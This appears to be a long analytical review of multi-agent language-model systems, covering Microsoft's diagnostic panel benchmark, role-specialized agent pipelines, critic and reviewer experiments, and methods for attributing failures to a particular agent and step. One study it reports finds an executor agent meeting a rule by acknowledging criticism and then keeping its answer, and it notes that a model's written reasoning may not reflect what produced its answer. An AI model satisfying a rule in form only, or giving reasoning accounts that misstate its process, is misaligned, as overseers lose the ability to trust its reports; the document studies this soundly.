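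The comparison that matters for the panel is in the figures that 字母榜 reports for the journal cases:

| Diagnostician | Correct | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors with references | 36% | $4,725 |
| GPT-5 alone | 78.9% | $8,409 |
| Panel using GPT-5 | 83.2% | $5,430 |
| Panel with a budget | 80.9% | $2,241 |

The panel beat the doctors by about 47 points and GPT-5 alone beat them by about 43, so the model achieved roughly nine tenths of the lead without the panel. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, draws the same conclusion from the study's data and adds that the panel amplified the gains from better models.

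The remaining 4.3 points are still worthwhile because they amount to about 13 more correct diagnoses out of 304 and remove a fifth of the mistakes GPT-5 made alone. The budgeted panel was slightly more accurate than GPT-5 alone and spent about a quarter as much on tests. If a fair comparison also shows this saving, it would be a better reason to use the panel than the small gain in accuracy.

One example the researchers chose to present shows the panel at its best. A patient had been falling for months, with weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 alone concentrated on nerve disease, ordered a series of tests and ended with a vague explanation that combined several causes. The panel connected the bleeding gums with an earlier gastric bypass and a diet that included little fruit. It ordered a vitamin C test, and the patient had scurvy. A challenger should prevent this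 kind of mistake, because nerve disease explains weak legs but not bleeding gums.

*Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (epocrates, 2026) summarises a different study, published in *Science*, that tested a single model without a panel. The model, OpenAI's o1, did better than physicians on a range of diagnostic tasks, including real emergency department cases. Since o1 is older than both o3 and GPT-5, this also suggests that most of the advantage over doctors comes from the model.

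### Were the doctors a fair comparison?

The doctors in the 2025 study were all generalists, 17 of them in primary care. They worked alone, could not look anything up, and averaged just under 12 minutes a case. The Stack, in *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*, asked whether Microsoft was "finding zebras, not recognising horses", a reference to the medical saying that doctors should consider common illnesses (horses) before rare ones (zebras). The journal picks cases because they are unusual, and a family doctor would normally refer such a patient to a specialist.

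The newer study partly addresses this. Access to references raised the doctors' score from 22% to 36%, so working without them had put the doctors at a disadvantage, though this explains only a small part of the gap. The emergency cases involve common illnesses more often, and on those cases the doctors did much better and the gap shrank from 47 points to 33.

Neither study compared the panel with specialists or a team of doctors. In the 2025 paper, Nori and colleagues ask whether the right comparison is an individual doctor or a whole hospital team. Hospital teams had already worked out the diagnoses that the journal published, so the 36% score is no reason to expect the same from a hospital's specialists.

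The patients are simulated too, which makes them easier to diagnose than real ones. They answer every question clearly, in clinical language, and never leave out a drug they are taking. The gatekeeper also has access to the diagnosis when it generates a missing result. In the Erdheim-Chester case it invented the normal IgG4 level, the biopsy findings and the X-rays, while the genetic test result came from the published case. Doctors reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's answers and concluded that none gave away a diagnosis. Still, invented results that fit the case will tend to be clearer than real ones, because a real biopsy needle can miss the diseased tissue and produce an inconclusive result.

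The 2025 cases also included no healthy patients and nobody with a harmless complaint, so that study couldn't measure how often the panel diagnoses a disease the patient doesn't have. The emergency cases are closer to ordinary practice. Nori, Daswani and colleagues write in *SDBench*, the benchmark's public page, that these cases come from anonymised hospital records and resemble discharge summaries. But hospital staff write discharge summaries after investigating the patient, when it's clearer which details mattered.

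EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the simulations can't establish whether patients would receive better treatment or recover more often. Microsoft plans to get closer to an answer with a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Patients will talk to the system directly, and researchers will compare its assessments with those doctors make independently. One aim is to find out whether the system can help decide which emergency patients need attention first. Microsoft hasn't given a start date.

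The same hospital has already tried something similar with Google's medical system, AMIE. 字母榜 reports that 98 patients described their symptoms to it from home before an appointment, while a doctor supervised each conversation live. That study tested feasibility. The planned Microsoft study won't measure outcomes either if it only compares the system's assessments with a doctor's, since the two could agree and both be wrong.

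### Could a hospital audit the panel?

In the 2025 announcement, King and Nori write that their approach "promotes auditability and resilience". The case for resilience is fairly good because the panel's instructions work with models from several companies, so a hospital could replace one model and keep the rest of the system. King and Nori offer no test of auditability.

Suppose a hospital used the panel on the patient with scurvy, and this time the panel missed the diagnosis. The transcript would contain every question, test order and result in sequence, so an investigator could establish that the panel never asked about diet and never ordered a vitamin C test. That is better than what many hospitals could reconstruct about a human doctor's thinking. But the hospital doesn't need a panel to get such a record, because the bare model has to ask questions and order tests in the same way, and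 its transcript would also show such omissions.

The panel adds the ranked list and the doctors' comments. An investigator could look for the turn at which nerve disease moved to first place, and check whether scurvy ever made the top three. But in the printed transcript, the list appears only in the two turns where the panel orders tests. If the decisive mistake was failing to ask a question, it may have happened in a turn with no list or comments. Dr. Checklist works silently throughout, so the record doesn't show whether it found anything. A hospital could fix some of this with little effort by requiring the full list and at least one objection at every turn.

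It would be harder to say which of the doctors was at fault. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov argue that when developers specify the coordination between agents explicitly, an investigator can attribute every output to a particular agent and its assignment. This depends on the agents being separate, as they were in the pair's own experiment. They published every agent's prompts, replies and tool calls, so anyone can check whether a debater started with a good forecast and gave it up after reading what the others wrote.

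An investigator can't make that check on the standard panel, because Dr. Challenger never gives an opinion before seeing everyone else's. One model writes all the lines and has the patient's information throughout, so if Dr. Challenger's lines omit the bleeding gums, the investigator can't look up whether Dr. Challenger was told about them. "Dr. Challenger failed" then means only that a sentence is missing from a reply. The sentences that do appear also may not reflect what led the model to its answer, which is a problem with any record of a model's reasoning.

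To get better evidence, the hospital could run the same case twenty times with Dr. Challenger's instructions and twenty times without them, and count how often the panel finds scurvy. If the counts were about the same, the instructions probably made little difference, however sensible Dr. Challenger's comments looked. If the panel did much better with the instructions, the hospital would know they were worth keeping, although it still couldn't be sure why they had failed in this run.

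Dr. Stewardship can veto a test, and the budgeted version can cancel one after seeing its price. If a patient comes to harm because nobody did a test, a lawyer will first want to know whether the panel considered it and decided it was too expensive. The printed transcript shows the tests that the panel ordered and a note approving them, but it doesn't list rejected ones. A test that the model considered and dropped before writing its reply would leave no trace. A hospital would need to log every proposed test, its estimated price and the reason for any rejection.

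It would also need the exact instructions in force at the time. In the Erdheim-Chester case, Dr. Stewardship approves the biopsy under a "tissue-proof rule", presumably a rule that some diagnoses require a tissue sample. The paper prints the bare model's instructions but not the panel's, so an auditor can't tell whether the rule existed or whether the panel applied it correctly.

The ensemble would be easier to investigate than the standard panel. Each of its panels works through the case separately and leaves its own transcript, and a final panel chooses among their diagnoses. If one panel had found scurvy and the final panel had chosen nerve disease, the hospital could see where the right answer was lost. If no panel had found scurvy, the hospital would know that the error came before the final choice. One practical obstacle is that the panels order tests independently. In the simulation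 this only adds to the bill, but a real patient would have to undergo every test that any panel ordered.

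## A planner, an executor and a critic: measuring who repairs and who harms

A hospital using an ensemble of Microsoft's diagnostic panels can check where a right answer was lost. In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Barrak (2025) checked this at every step of a smaller team. A planner, an executor and a critic worked in sequence on 673 multiple-choice questions. Because every question had a known answer, Barrak could count how often an agent corrected a mistake and how often it changed a right answer to a wrong one.

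The counting method is simple and useful. Barrak also concludes that an "accountable" handoff between agents raises accuracy and that the planner matters most, and the published tables support these conclusions much less well. ("Accountable" here means that the system records each agent's answer and can name the one at fault. No person or organisation has to answer for anything.)

### The rules

The planner reads the question and proposes an answer. The executor receives the question and the planner's answer, then gives its own. The critic receives both earlier answers and gives a third, which becomes the team's answer. Despite its name, the planner attempts the whole question, like the other two.

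Call the three answers P, E and C, and the right answer y. The rules for repair and harm are:

| Event | Condition |
|---|---|
| Executor repairs | P ≠ y and E = y |
| Executor harms | P = y and E ≠ y |
| Critic repairs | E ≠ y and C = y |
| Critic harms | E = y and C ≠ y |

When the team's final answer is wrong, a further rule attributes the origin of the error to the critic if E was right and C was wrong, to the executor if P was right and E was wrong, and to the planner in all other cases.

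Suppose the team works out a dose for four invented patients, each of whom needs 15 mg:

| Patient | Planner | Executor | Critic | Repairs and harms | Origin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 mg | 15 mg | 15 mg | Executor repairs | None |
| 2 | 15 mg | 20 mg | 20 mg | Executor harms | Executor |
| 3 | 20 mg | 15 mg | 10 mg | Executor repairs, critic harms | Critic |
| 4 | 20 mg | 30 mg | 10 mg | None | Planner |

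The first three verdicts seem fair, although the critic gets no blame for approving patient 2's wrong dose. The fourth is odd because the rules assign the whole failure to the planner, even though the executor and the critic both rejected the planner's answer and each made a new mistake.

### What the three models did

The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a version of Claude, which the paper names as Claude 3.5 Sonnet when it introduces the models and as Claude Sonnet 4 in the results. Barrak tested eight of the 27 possible ways to fill the three roles. There were 263 questions from standardised exams such as the SAT, 127 on programming and 283 on logic.

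These are the shares of questions on which each model was wrong as planner:

| Planner | Exams | Programming | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 7.35% | 0.79% | 15.19% |
| Claude | 13.43% | 3.94% | 22.03% |
| GPT-4o | 40.49% | 11.02% | 28.62% |

And these are the repair and harm rates in the other two roles:

| Model | Executor repairs | Executor harms | Critic repairs | Critic harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
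| Gemini | 1.27% | 0.25% | 2.66% | 0.25% |
| Claude | 10.01% | 0.25% | 3.04% | 1.90% |
| GPT-4o | 2.28% | 1.33% | 5.20% | 0.89% |

Barrak recommends giving each model the role it seems best at, with Gemini as planner, Claude as executor and GPT-4o as critic.

The paper describes the rates in the second table as covering all the experiments, but they fit only the exam questions. For example, 10.01% is 79 of the 789 exam answers Claude gave as executor. Across the eight teams, 1,727 right first answers plus 179 repairs minus 30 harms also comes to 1,876, the number of exam questions the teams finally got right.

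The rates are also shares of all answers, including those with nothing to repair. Claude repaired 10.01% of the 789 answers it received, but only about 161 of those were wrong, so it repaired about half of the wrong answers. By the same calculation, Gemini repaired about 14% and GPT-4o about 8%. These estimates assume that each planner made about as many mistakes in one team as in another. The comparison is still biased in Claude's favour, because many of the mistakes it received came from GPT-4o, the weakest planner, and were probably easier to spot.

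GPT-4o's reputation as a critic has a similar explanation. At least 34 of its 41 repairs came in the team where it filled all three roles and made many errors to correct. There was much less to repair when Gemini was the planner. The recommended team scored the same as Gemini alone on the exam and programming questions, and slightly worse on logic (83.75% against 84.45%). No team beat Gemini alone by more than three questions on any set.

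The accountable teams cost about two to three times as much as single models. The median time per question rose from about 2 seconds in the lightest set-ups to 20–25 seconds in the heaviest. A hospital preparing a discharge letter could easily wait that long, but it would need some benefit to justify the extra cost.

### Where the 36 points came from

Barrak ran each team in a "simple" version and an "accountable" one. In the simple version, each agent receives the question and the current answer and replies with one letter. In the accountable version, the system checks and records each agent's output and passes it on in a consistent format. The accountable version was more accurate in 17 of the 24 comparisons, less accurate in five and equally accurate in two. The largest gain was on programming, where the all-Claude team's accuracy rose from 61.42% to 97.64%.

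Writing down an answer can't change it, so something else must have differed between the versions. The planner's results show where to look. The planner in an accountable team sees only the question, just as a model working alone does, and should therefore do about equally well. These are the shares of right answers:

| Model | Exams, alone | Exams, as planner | Programming, alone | Programming, as planner | Logic, alone | Logic, as planner |
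|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 92.40% | 92.65% | 99.21% | 99.21% | 84.45% | 84.81% |
| Claude | 58.20% | 86.57% | 53.54% | 96.06% | 79.51% | 77.97% |
| GPT-4o | 43.70% | 59.51% | 69.29% | 88.98% | 67.49% | 71.38% |

On programming, GPT-4o's score as planner rose by nearly 20 points to 88.98% before any handoff, so the handoff can't have produced that gain. The full all-GPT-4o team also scored 88.98%, so its executor and critic added nothing overall. Claude scored 96.06% as planner, and the full all-Claude team got only two more of the 127 questions right.

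The most likely cause is a difference in the prompts or the answer format. The paper doesn't print the prompts, although Barrak says they are available separately. Working alone, GPT-4o cost a median of $0.0009 per programming question, which at the listed price buys at most 45 tokens of output, so it can hardly have written out any reasoning before choosing a letter. If the planner's prompt let it reason first, that alone could explain the improvement. It would also explain why Gemini barely changed, since that model already reasons before replying. This explanation fits Claude less well, because its costs allow for up to 360 tokens. Perhaps the program that extracted the letters misread some of Claude's replies when it worked alone.

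Some teams did gain after the first answer. In the simple version, the programming score depended almost entirely on which model came last. Teams scored 99% when it was Gemini, 72–73% when it was GPT-4o and 61–64% when it was Claude. Gemini alone was almost always right, yet two Gemini agents followed by GPT-4o scored 71.65%, so GPT-4o must have discarded many right answers. In the accountable version, the same team scored 98.43%. GPT-4o alone scored about 89% under those conditions, so perhaps nine or ten points of the 27-point gain came from using Gemini's answers.

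The later agents clearly helped on the exam questions too. The all-GPT-4o team gained nearly 18 points, from about 59.5% to 77.19%. The simple version of that team also improved. If its first agent did as well as GPT-4o alone, the team rose from 43.70% to 57.41%, or nearly 14 points. On that assumption, about 16 of the 20 points separating the two versions' final scores come from the better start and about 4 from the later agents. It is reasonable to guess that the handoff contributed those 4 points, though better prompts for the later agents could also explain them.

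Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Precise but Uncoupled*, came closer to a fair test. They had a planner, an executor and a reviewer, all running on the same model, solve 4,181 competition mathematics problems. In one variation, they changed only one thing, requiring the executor to acknowledge the reviewer's criticism explicitly. Accuracy fell from 85.2% to 82.5%, and the share of useful criticisms that changed the next answer fell from 33.6% to 17.5%. The executor could apparently satisfy the rule by acknowledging the criticism and then keeping its answer. Placing the criticism directly in the text the executor was working from raised accuracy to 86.3%. The design of a handoff therefore matters, but in this experiment it changed accuracy by less than three percentage points in either direction.

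### Does the planner matter most?

Barrak writes that the vast majority of failures the team couldn't recover from began with the planner. This follows partly from the origin rule, which counts the planner as the origin whenever all three agents are wrong.

The teams gave 228 wrong final answers on the exam questions. The critic had spoiled a right answer in 19 of these cases, and the executor in at most 11. That leaves at least 198, or 87%, for the planner. If responsibility went instead to the last agent that could have prevented the failure, the critic would be responsible for all 228, even though the recorded answers would be the same. If a hospital used either rule to decide which agent to replace, its decision would depend largely on which rule it had chosen. In the case of the discharge letter, the records agent would be responsible under Barrak's rule.

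The planner error rates don't depend on the origin rule, and they are better evidence. The three teams with Gemini as planner were the top three on both the exam and the logic questions. But a team could recover from a bad start. With GPT-4o as planner, Claude as executor and Gemini as critic, accuracy on the exam questions rose from about 59.5% to 90.87%, within three points of the best team. On all three sets of questions, every team with Gemini in any role did better than every team without it. Having the strongest model on the team seems to have mattered more than having it go first.

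In many real systems, a planner divides up the job and an executor carries it out with tools. Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments*, tested such teams using four commercial models in all 16 pairings of planner and executor. The planner's quality limited the results in some fields, and the executor's did in others. On software repair, GPT-5.4 planning for the cheaper MiniMax-M2.7 scored 44 points higher than single-model teams would have at the same cost. With the roles reversed, the pair scored 8 points below that baseline. On questions about financial documents, it hardly mattered which model took which role. A bank therefore can't assume that its best model belongs in the planner's role, and would have to test the pairings on its own work.

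### What happens when a critic objects

Agents often replace one wrong answer with another, which is neither repair nor harm. In *Detection Without Correction*, Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026) studied debates and self-correction on mathematics and science questions. When an agent changed an answer, the new answer was wrong 53% to 94% of the time, depending on the model and the test.

They also say that under 2% of all changes turned a right answer into a wrong one, but this doesn't fit all their results. When GPT-4.1 reviewed its own answers to a set of graduate-level science questions, it changed about 22 in every 100, and about 7 of the new answers were right. Its accuracy still fell by 2 points, so it must also have changed many right answers to wrong ones.

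*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) counted every outcome separately. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted 100 olympiad mathematics problems and got 52 right. Different reviewers then checked the same 100 solutions, and Gemini revised its answer once whenever a reviewer rejected it. Because all reviewers started from the same solutions, better initial answers can't explain any difference between their results, whereas they could in Barrak's comparison.

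| Result of a rejection | Same model as reviewer | Model from another company |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer became right | 9 | 12 |
| Right answer became wrong | 3 | 0 |
| Wrong answer became another wrong answer | 23 | 12 |
| Wrong answer stayed the same | 9 | 3 |
| Right answer stayed the same | 15 | 1 |
| All rejections | 59 | 28 |

The model reviewing its own work caught more of the errors, 85% against 56%, but it also rejected 18 of its 52 right answers. Only three of those became wrong, because the executor ignored the other 15 objections. An executor that acted on more of them might have ended up with fewer right answers than it started with, a risk that the harm count alone doesn't show.

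Review by the other company's model raised the score from 52 to 64, and self-review raised it to 58. Tanveer doesn't claim that the other company's model was the better reviewer overall, because a gap of six problems could be due to chance. A third, much weaker reviewer approved 98 of the 100 solutions, changed no final answers and doubled token use.

Agents can ignore good objections too. Yang and colleagues compared their planner, executor and reviewer with three equals who all had to approve an answer before submitting it. The reviewer's warnings were more reliable, with 86.1% pointing to a real error, compared with 64.4% among the equals. But a useful warning changed the next answer only 33.6% of the time in the team with a reviewer, compared with 93.5% among the equals. The equals solved more problems, 89.2% against 85.2%, but used about one and a half times as many tokens. They were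 also easier to mislead. After a false warning, they kept the right answer 71% of the time, compared with 92% for the executor in the other team.

Acting on criticism doesn't guarantee a better result, however. In a smaller repeat of the experiment with another model, Gemma 3, the team with the reviewer acted on only 9% of useful warnings but solved more problems than the team of equals (65.6% against 58.7%).

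Whether nobody noticed an error, or one agent noticed it and another ignored it, could be very important to an investigation, even though the final answer is the same in both cases. If the checking agent had objected to the old kidney test and the team had sent the letter anyway, the patient's lawyer would want to see the objection. Barrak's rules use only the three answers, so they can't show whether an objection was ignored. A hospital would also need to store what the critic objected to and what the next agent did about it.

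### Working without an answer key

All these counts require someone to know the right answer, and in live work nobody does at the time. Barrak acknowledges this and suggests substitutes, including self-consistency checks, verifier agents and software tests. A self-consistency check runs the same question through a model several times and compares the answers. It wouldn't have helped with the discharge letter, because every recalculation from the old test value gives the same wrong dose. A verifier agent can raise false alarms, so its own repair and harm rates would need to be measured.

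Another substitute is the user's reaction. Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues (2026), in *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals*, describe their own company's system for financial analysis, in which critic agents can send work back. The critics intervened in 392 of 522 live sessions, and users rejected the final result in 41. The company counts the other 481 as successes, although a user can accept a wrong result, as the doctor did with the discharge letter.

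Vijayaraghavan and colleagues admit that user reactions also can't be used to measure how often the critics rejected good work. They still count each of the 392 interventions as catching an error, which gives a starting error rate of 75%, though some of those drafts may have been fine. In a small test, they asked a single model to verify five correct account reconciliations, and it changed three of them to wrong ones.

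An organisation can also plant errors so that it knows where each one started. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) planted 346 wrong numbers in the work of a four-agent team that writes financial reports. In their example, they change Boeing's cost of goods sold from $63.1 billion to $71.2 billion. An analyst agent calculates a cost increase from the wrong figure, a writer agent attributes the increase to supply chain problems, and a reviewer agent without access to the source documents approves the report. GPT-4o, also working without the sources, spotted 72.0% of the planted errors right after the first step but only 50.9% in the finished report.

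When a program compared the numbers with reference values at every handoff, the share of errors that survived fell from 60.7% to 16.2%. Singh and Pawar also report that a single check at the end barely helped, with 58.4% surviving. But the end check could only flag errors, while the handoff checks could pass corrections to the next agent, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of checking early. The reference values were also a kind of answer key, which a bank would have to replace with figures from the original filings.

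Planted errors are informative only if they resemble real ones. To study the mistake in the discharge letter, where the number was real but old, a hospital could give its agents files in which an outdated kidney test is easier to find than the latest one. It would learn little about that mistake by changing numbers at random.

It would also need to include files with nothing wrong. *MemDoctor* (2026), a study of errors in agents' memory, measures the net gain from a repair method as

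net gain = (wrong answers made right − right answers made wrong) / all answers

and warns that a test on known failures alone would hide the damage. The difference can be large. As an executor on the exam questions, GPT-4o made 12 repairs and did harm 7 times in 526 answers, a net gain of about 1%. If the test had included only questions the planner got wrong, the 7 harms would not have appeared at all.

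The most direct method is to create an answer key for a sample. A hospital could have a pharmacist work out the right dose for several hundred past patients, run the agents on those files and apply the rules for repair and harm. It would measure repairs fairly quickly if the first agent made many mistakes. Harm takes longer to measure because it is rarer, and each of Barrak's harm rates is based on 2 to 10 cases. Even if the hospital checked 300 letters and found no harm, the agents could still be harming up to about one letter in a hundred.

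## Finding the agent and the step that caused a failure

Repair and harm rates describe how a team behaves over hundreds of questions. An investigator looking into harm to a patient has a single failed run, sometimes with more than 100 steps, and needs to find which agent went wrong and where. Since 2025, researchers have tried to automate this search, usually by giving the log to another language model. They can check how often the model is right using two datasets of failures that people have already investigated: Who&When, from 2025, and TraceElephant, from April 2026. The datasets use different definitions of the step that caused a failure, and for the discharge letter those definitions lead to different agents.

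### Who&When: the earliest decisive error

Who&When contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems. Magentic-One, Microsoft's team of agents with an orchestrator and a fixed set of specialists, produced 58 of the runs. The other 126 come from CaptainAgent, a program that assembles a new team for each task. Most of the tasks are questions that require web searches, documents and some calculation to answer.

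The dataset defines a decisive error through a thought experiment. Take a failed run, correct what the agent did at step *i*, leave the earlier steps as they were, and let the team carry on from there. Write Z = 1 if a run fails and Z = 0 if it succeeds. The error at step *i* is decisive if

Z(original run) = 1 and Z(run corrected at step i) = 0

If several steps pass this test, the earliest one counts:

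decisive step = the smallest i for which Z(run corrected at step i) = 0

The responsible agent is the one that acted at the earliest step where a correction would have prevented the failure. In the discharge letter example, correcting any of the three agents would have led to the right dose, so the records agent is responsible because it acted first.

Experts produced the labels in Who&When by reading the logs and judging what a correction would have changed, without rerunning the systems, as Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) note in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. The work took about 84 hours, or nearly half an hour per failure, and the annotators were uncertain about 15% to 30% of their labels.

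The researchers tried three ways of getting a model to find the labelled step. In the first, the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step. In the second, it reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it considers decisive. In the third, it decides which half of the log contains the error, then repeats the process on that half until one step remains.

All three have obvious weaknesses. A model that reads the whole log can lose track of details, and a model that goes step by step has to judge an error before seeing whether another agent corrects it. Halving is quick, since seven answers are enough for 128 steps, but one wrong answer discards the right step for good. If each answer is right 80% of the time, all seven are right only about 21% of the time:

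0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21

The best result was 53.5% accuracy in identifying the agent and 14.2% in identifying the step. The step figure is close to chance. According to Liao and colleagues, picking a step at random is right 19% of the time on the short logs from CaptainAgent's teams and 4% of the time on the much longer ones from Magentic-One.

### TraceElephant: what each agent saw

The logs in Who&When contain what each agent wrote but not what it received. Suppose the hospital's log showed only that the dosing agent had recommended the standard dose. Developers couldn't tell whether the records agent was at fault for not passing on the date of the kidney test or the dosing agent was at fault for ignoring it. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, estimate that developers couldn't reliably attribute at least 21% of the failures in Who&When from logs like these.

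The TraceElephant dataset contains 220 failures from new runs of CaptainAgent, Magentic-One, and SWE-Agent, a single coding agent whose planning and tool-using parts count as separate components. A program between the agents and their models recorded every request and reply. Each failure comes with a working copy of the system that an investigator can rerun.

Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o the correct answer to each task and let it choose which steps of the trace to open. It identified the right agent in 65.9% of failures and the right step in 30.3%. These figures fell to 59.1% and 26.1% when it wasn't given the correct answer. A hospital investigating a bleed will usually know what the dose should have been, so the higher figures are probably more relevant there.

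The researchers then hid parts of the trace. "System details" here means the task, the agents' set-up and the design of the system.

| What the model could see | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| No system details | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

Hiding only the inputs cut step accuracy by more than a third. Without the inputs or system details, GPT-4o did about as well as models had done on Who&When, so incomplete logs probably explain some of those early results.

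The model next proposed up to three suspect steps and tested each one. It reran the system up to that step, changed the agent's input to steer it away from the suspected mistake, and observed the next three steps. Step accuracy rose to 33.3%, meaning the model identified the right step in about six more of the 220 failures, and agent accuracy rose to 66.7%.

Watching three steps after a correction can show that the agents behave better, but not that the task would have succeeded. Chen and colleagues stopped at three steps because many failures came from the design of the whole system, and correcting one step often didn't guarantee success. If they are right, some of these runs may have had no single decisive error.

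Early errors were especially hard to locate. In Magentic-One's runs, the model found the right step 52% of the time when the error was in the last third of the run, and 8% of the time when it was in the first third. A bad plan can look reasonable until something that depends on it fails much later.

People found the task difficult too. Before the three annotators discussed their labels, their agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. Krippendorff suggests relying on data above 0.8 and drawing only tentative conclusions from data between 0.667 and 0.8. The initial agent labels were in the tentative range, and the initial step labels were just below it. The annotators then discussed the uncertain cases until they all agreed on a single label for every failure, though a group can agree on a wrong answer.

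### The discharge letter under both definitions

TraceElephant defines the decisive step as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable, taking the agents' roles into account. If a later agent is explicitly assigned to catch an error, the run is recoverable until that agent misses it. In Chen and colleagues' example, one agent invents a fact and a verifier fails to notice it two steps later, so the verifier is the responsible agent.

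The same reasoning makes the checking agent responsible for the discharge letter. The letter could still have come out right after the records agent copied the old test, because the checking agent had instructions to find errors. Once the checking agent approved the draft, no other agent would review it. For the same trace, Who&When's rule therefore selects the first agent in the chain, while TraceElephant's selects the last.

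The second verdict also depends on what the checking agent could have done. It couldn't open the laboratory results, but it could have objected that the test had no date. If that objection would have been enough, the letter was still recoverable. If only a comparison with the laboratory results would have helped, the checking agent could not have saved the letter, and the fault lies earlier. *DeFA* (2026), a method for automatic attribution, uses a model to assess whether a correct alternative was feasible at each suspect step. But the failure can't be attributed to the IT department under either dataset's definition, because its decision that the checking agent didn't need access wasn't a step in the run.

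*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) adds a rule for handoffs. If an instruction already contains the error and the recipient carries it out faithfully, the instruction is the root cause. The recipient's step is the root cause only if it introduces a new error. The benchmark also labels the responsible role separately from the root step, so the responsible role need not be the one that took that step. A hospital could record that the records agent introduced the error and still hold the checking agent responsible for missing it.

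The earliest error is a sensible place to start a repair, since fixing it leaves nothing downstream to clean up. It isn't always the most actionable point for repairing a failure, although *DCFA* (2026) calls it that. Making the records agent copy dates would prevent this mistake, while giving the checking agent access to the laboratory results would catch it and also catch a mistyped value or a test from the wrong patient. The hospital can't tell from the label for this one letter which repair helps more, but it could find out by trying both on other letters.

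TraceElephant's definition has an advantage for assigning blame because it depends on what each agent was supposed to do. Thompson argued that singling out one cause among several usually requires this kind of judgement. Under Who&When's rule, a checking agent that approved everything would not be responsible for a failure if another agent had made a decisive error first.

But TraceElephant's rule moves the blame towards the end of the chain, where the doctor is. If the hospital counts her as part of the system, with the job of checking letters, then the letter could still have been corrected until she signed it. The rule would then place the blame on her, however little time she had for each letter. A hospital would have to decide whether a person counts as part of the system, which Chen and colleagues didn't have to do because all the components in TraceElephant are software.

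### Several decisive errors, or none

Who&When's definition works well when a run contains one mistake. With two mistakes, the result depends on how they combine:

| How the errors combine | Correct only the first | Correct only the second | Decisive errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The run fails only if both occur | Success | Success | Both, so the earlier one counts |
| Either is enough for failure | Failure | Failure | None |

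The discharge letter is a failure of the first type, with three omissions instead of two.

For the second type, suppose the letter also prescribed penicillin to a patient with a recorded penicillin allergy. Correcting only the blood thinner dose or only the penicillin prescription would leave the other dangerous error, and the letter would still fail. Neither error is decisive, so the formula takes the smallest member of an empty set, which does not exist. The formula therefore identifies no responsible agent, although it would if the letter contained only one of the two errors.

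An investigator could avoid this problem by treating the two as separate failures and running the test on each, or by asking which errors must be fixed together to make the letter correct. Either way, the investigator may identify more than one agent.

When several steps qualify, *DeFA* has a model compare how directly each one explains the failure and how strong the evidence is. This is more flexible than always choosing the earliest step, but two investigators could easily disagree about which explanation is more direct. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that many failures have several plausible attributions and introduces a dataset that allows for them. It concludes that models seemed bad at attribution largely because earlier datasets were limited.

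Another approach is to look for every error. Hou, Pitre and colleagues (2026), in *EDGE*, start from runs in which people have marked all the errors by type and place. They then work out which types tend to lead to which others. They draw an arrow from type A to type B if A usually comes first and if B is more common in runs that contain A:

P(B occurs, given A) − P(B occurs, given no A) > 0

A model first lists the errors it finds in a run, then checks the run again for the types of error that those tend to cause. If a hospital's records showed that undated test results often precede wrong doses, a model that found an undated result would then look for a wrong dose.

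To check some of the arrows, Hou and colleagues removed error A from a run, let the agents continue reasoning, and looked at whether B still appeared. They kept all tool results unchanged. This isolates A's effect on later reasoning, but it couldn't test the most natural correction to the discharge letter, which is a new search that returns yesterday's kidney test.

The method usually improved accuracy at identifying which types of error a run contained, but identifying both an error's type and its location remained very hard. With the model Mistral Small 3.1, accuracy on this joint task rose from 3.8% to 12.3% on general research tasks and fell from 1.6% to 0.9% on software tasks. The researchers built the graph of error types from all the annotated runs, apparently including the ones they tested on, so the gains on a new system might be smaller.

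### The methods of 2026

Most newer methods for finding a single decisive error first work out which steps used information from which other steps. Liao and colleagues' method, EMFA, starts at the step where the failure becomes visible and follows the information backwards. A model marks where errors enter, where other agents pass them on, and where somebody corrects them. It also looks for loops in which agents keep repeating an attempt that doesn't work. This leaves at most four candidates, and the model judges whether repairing each one would have prevented the failure. Liao and colleagues call this last stage "counterfactual verification", but the model doesn't rerun anything. With CaptainAgent's teams, looking for loops raised step accuracy from 33% to 50%.

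Knowing where information came from doesn't show which agent got it wrong. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a team asked to find the two American presidents' birthplaces that are farthest apart. Its code correctly returned Braintree and Honolulu, but the next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake went into the final answer. A graph of the information flow would connect all these steps without identifying the misreading. *BLADE* therefore also labels how the receiving agent used its source at selected handoffs, for example faithfully, by misreading it, or by adopting it without verification. Across four sets of failures, adding these labels to the graph raised accuracy in identifying the step responsible by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points.

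In the discharge letter case, BLADE might well produce evidence against the dosing agent, which used the figure of 62 without checking how old it was, though neither dataset's definition covers that agent.

*CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) selects what the model has to read. A program works backwards from the final result, following handoffs and distinctive numbers or phrases that recur in different agents' records. The model then gets the steps this finds in detail and a brief outline of the rest. In the loan example, the misread revenue of £48 million would probably link the agents that repeated it. Omissions are harder to trace this way, because something left out, such as a date, doesn't recur in the records.

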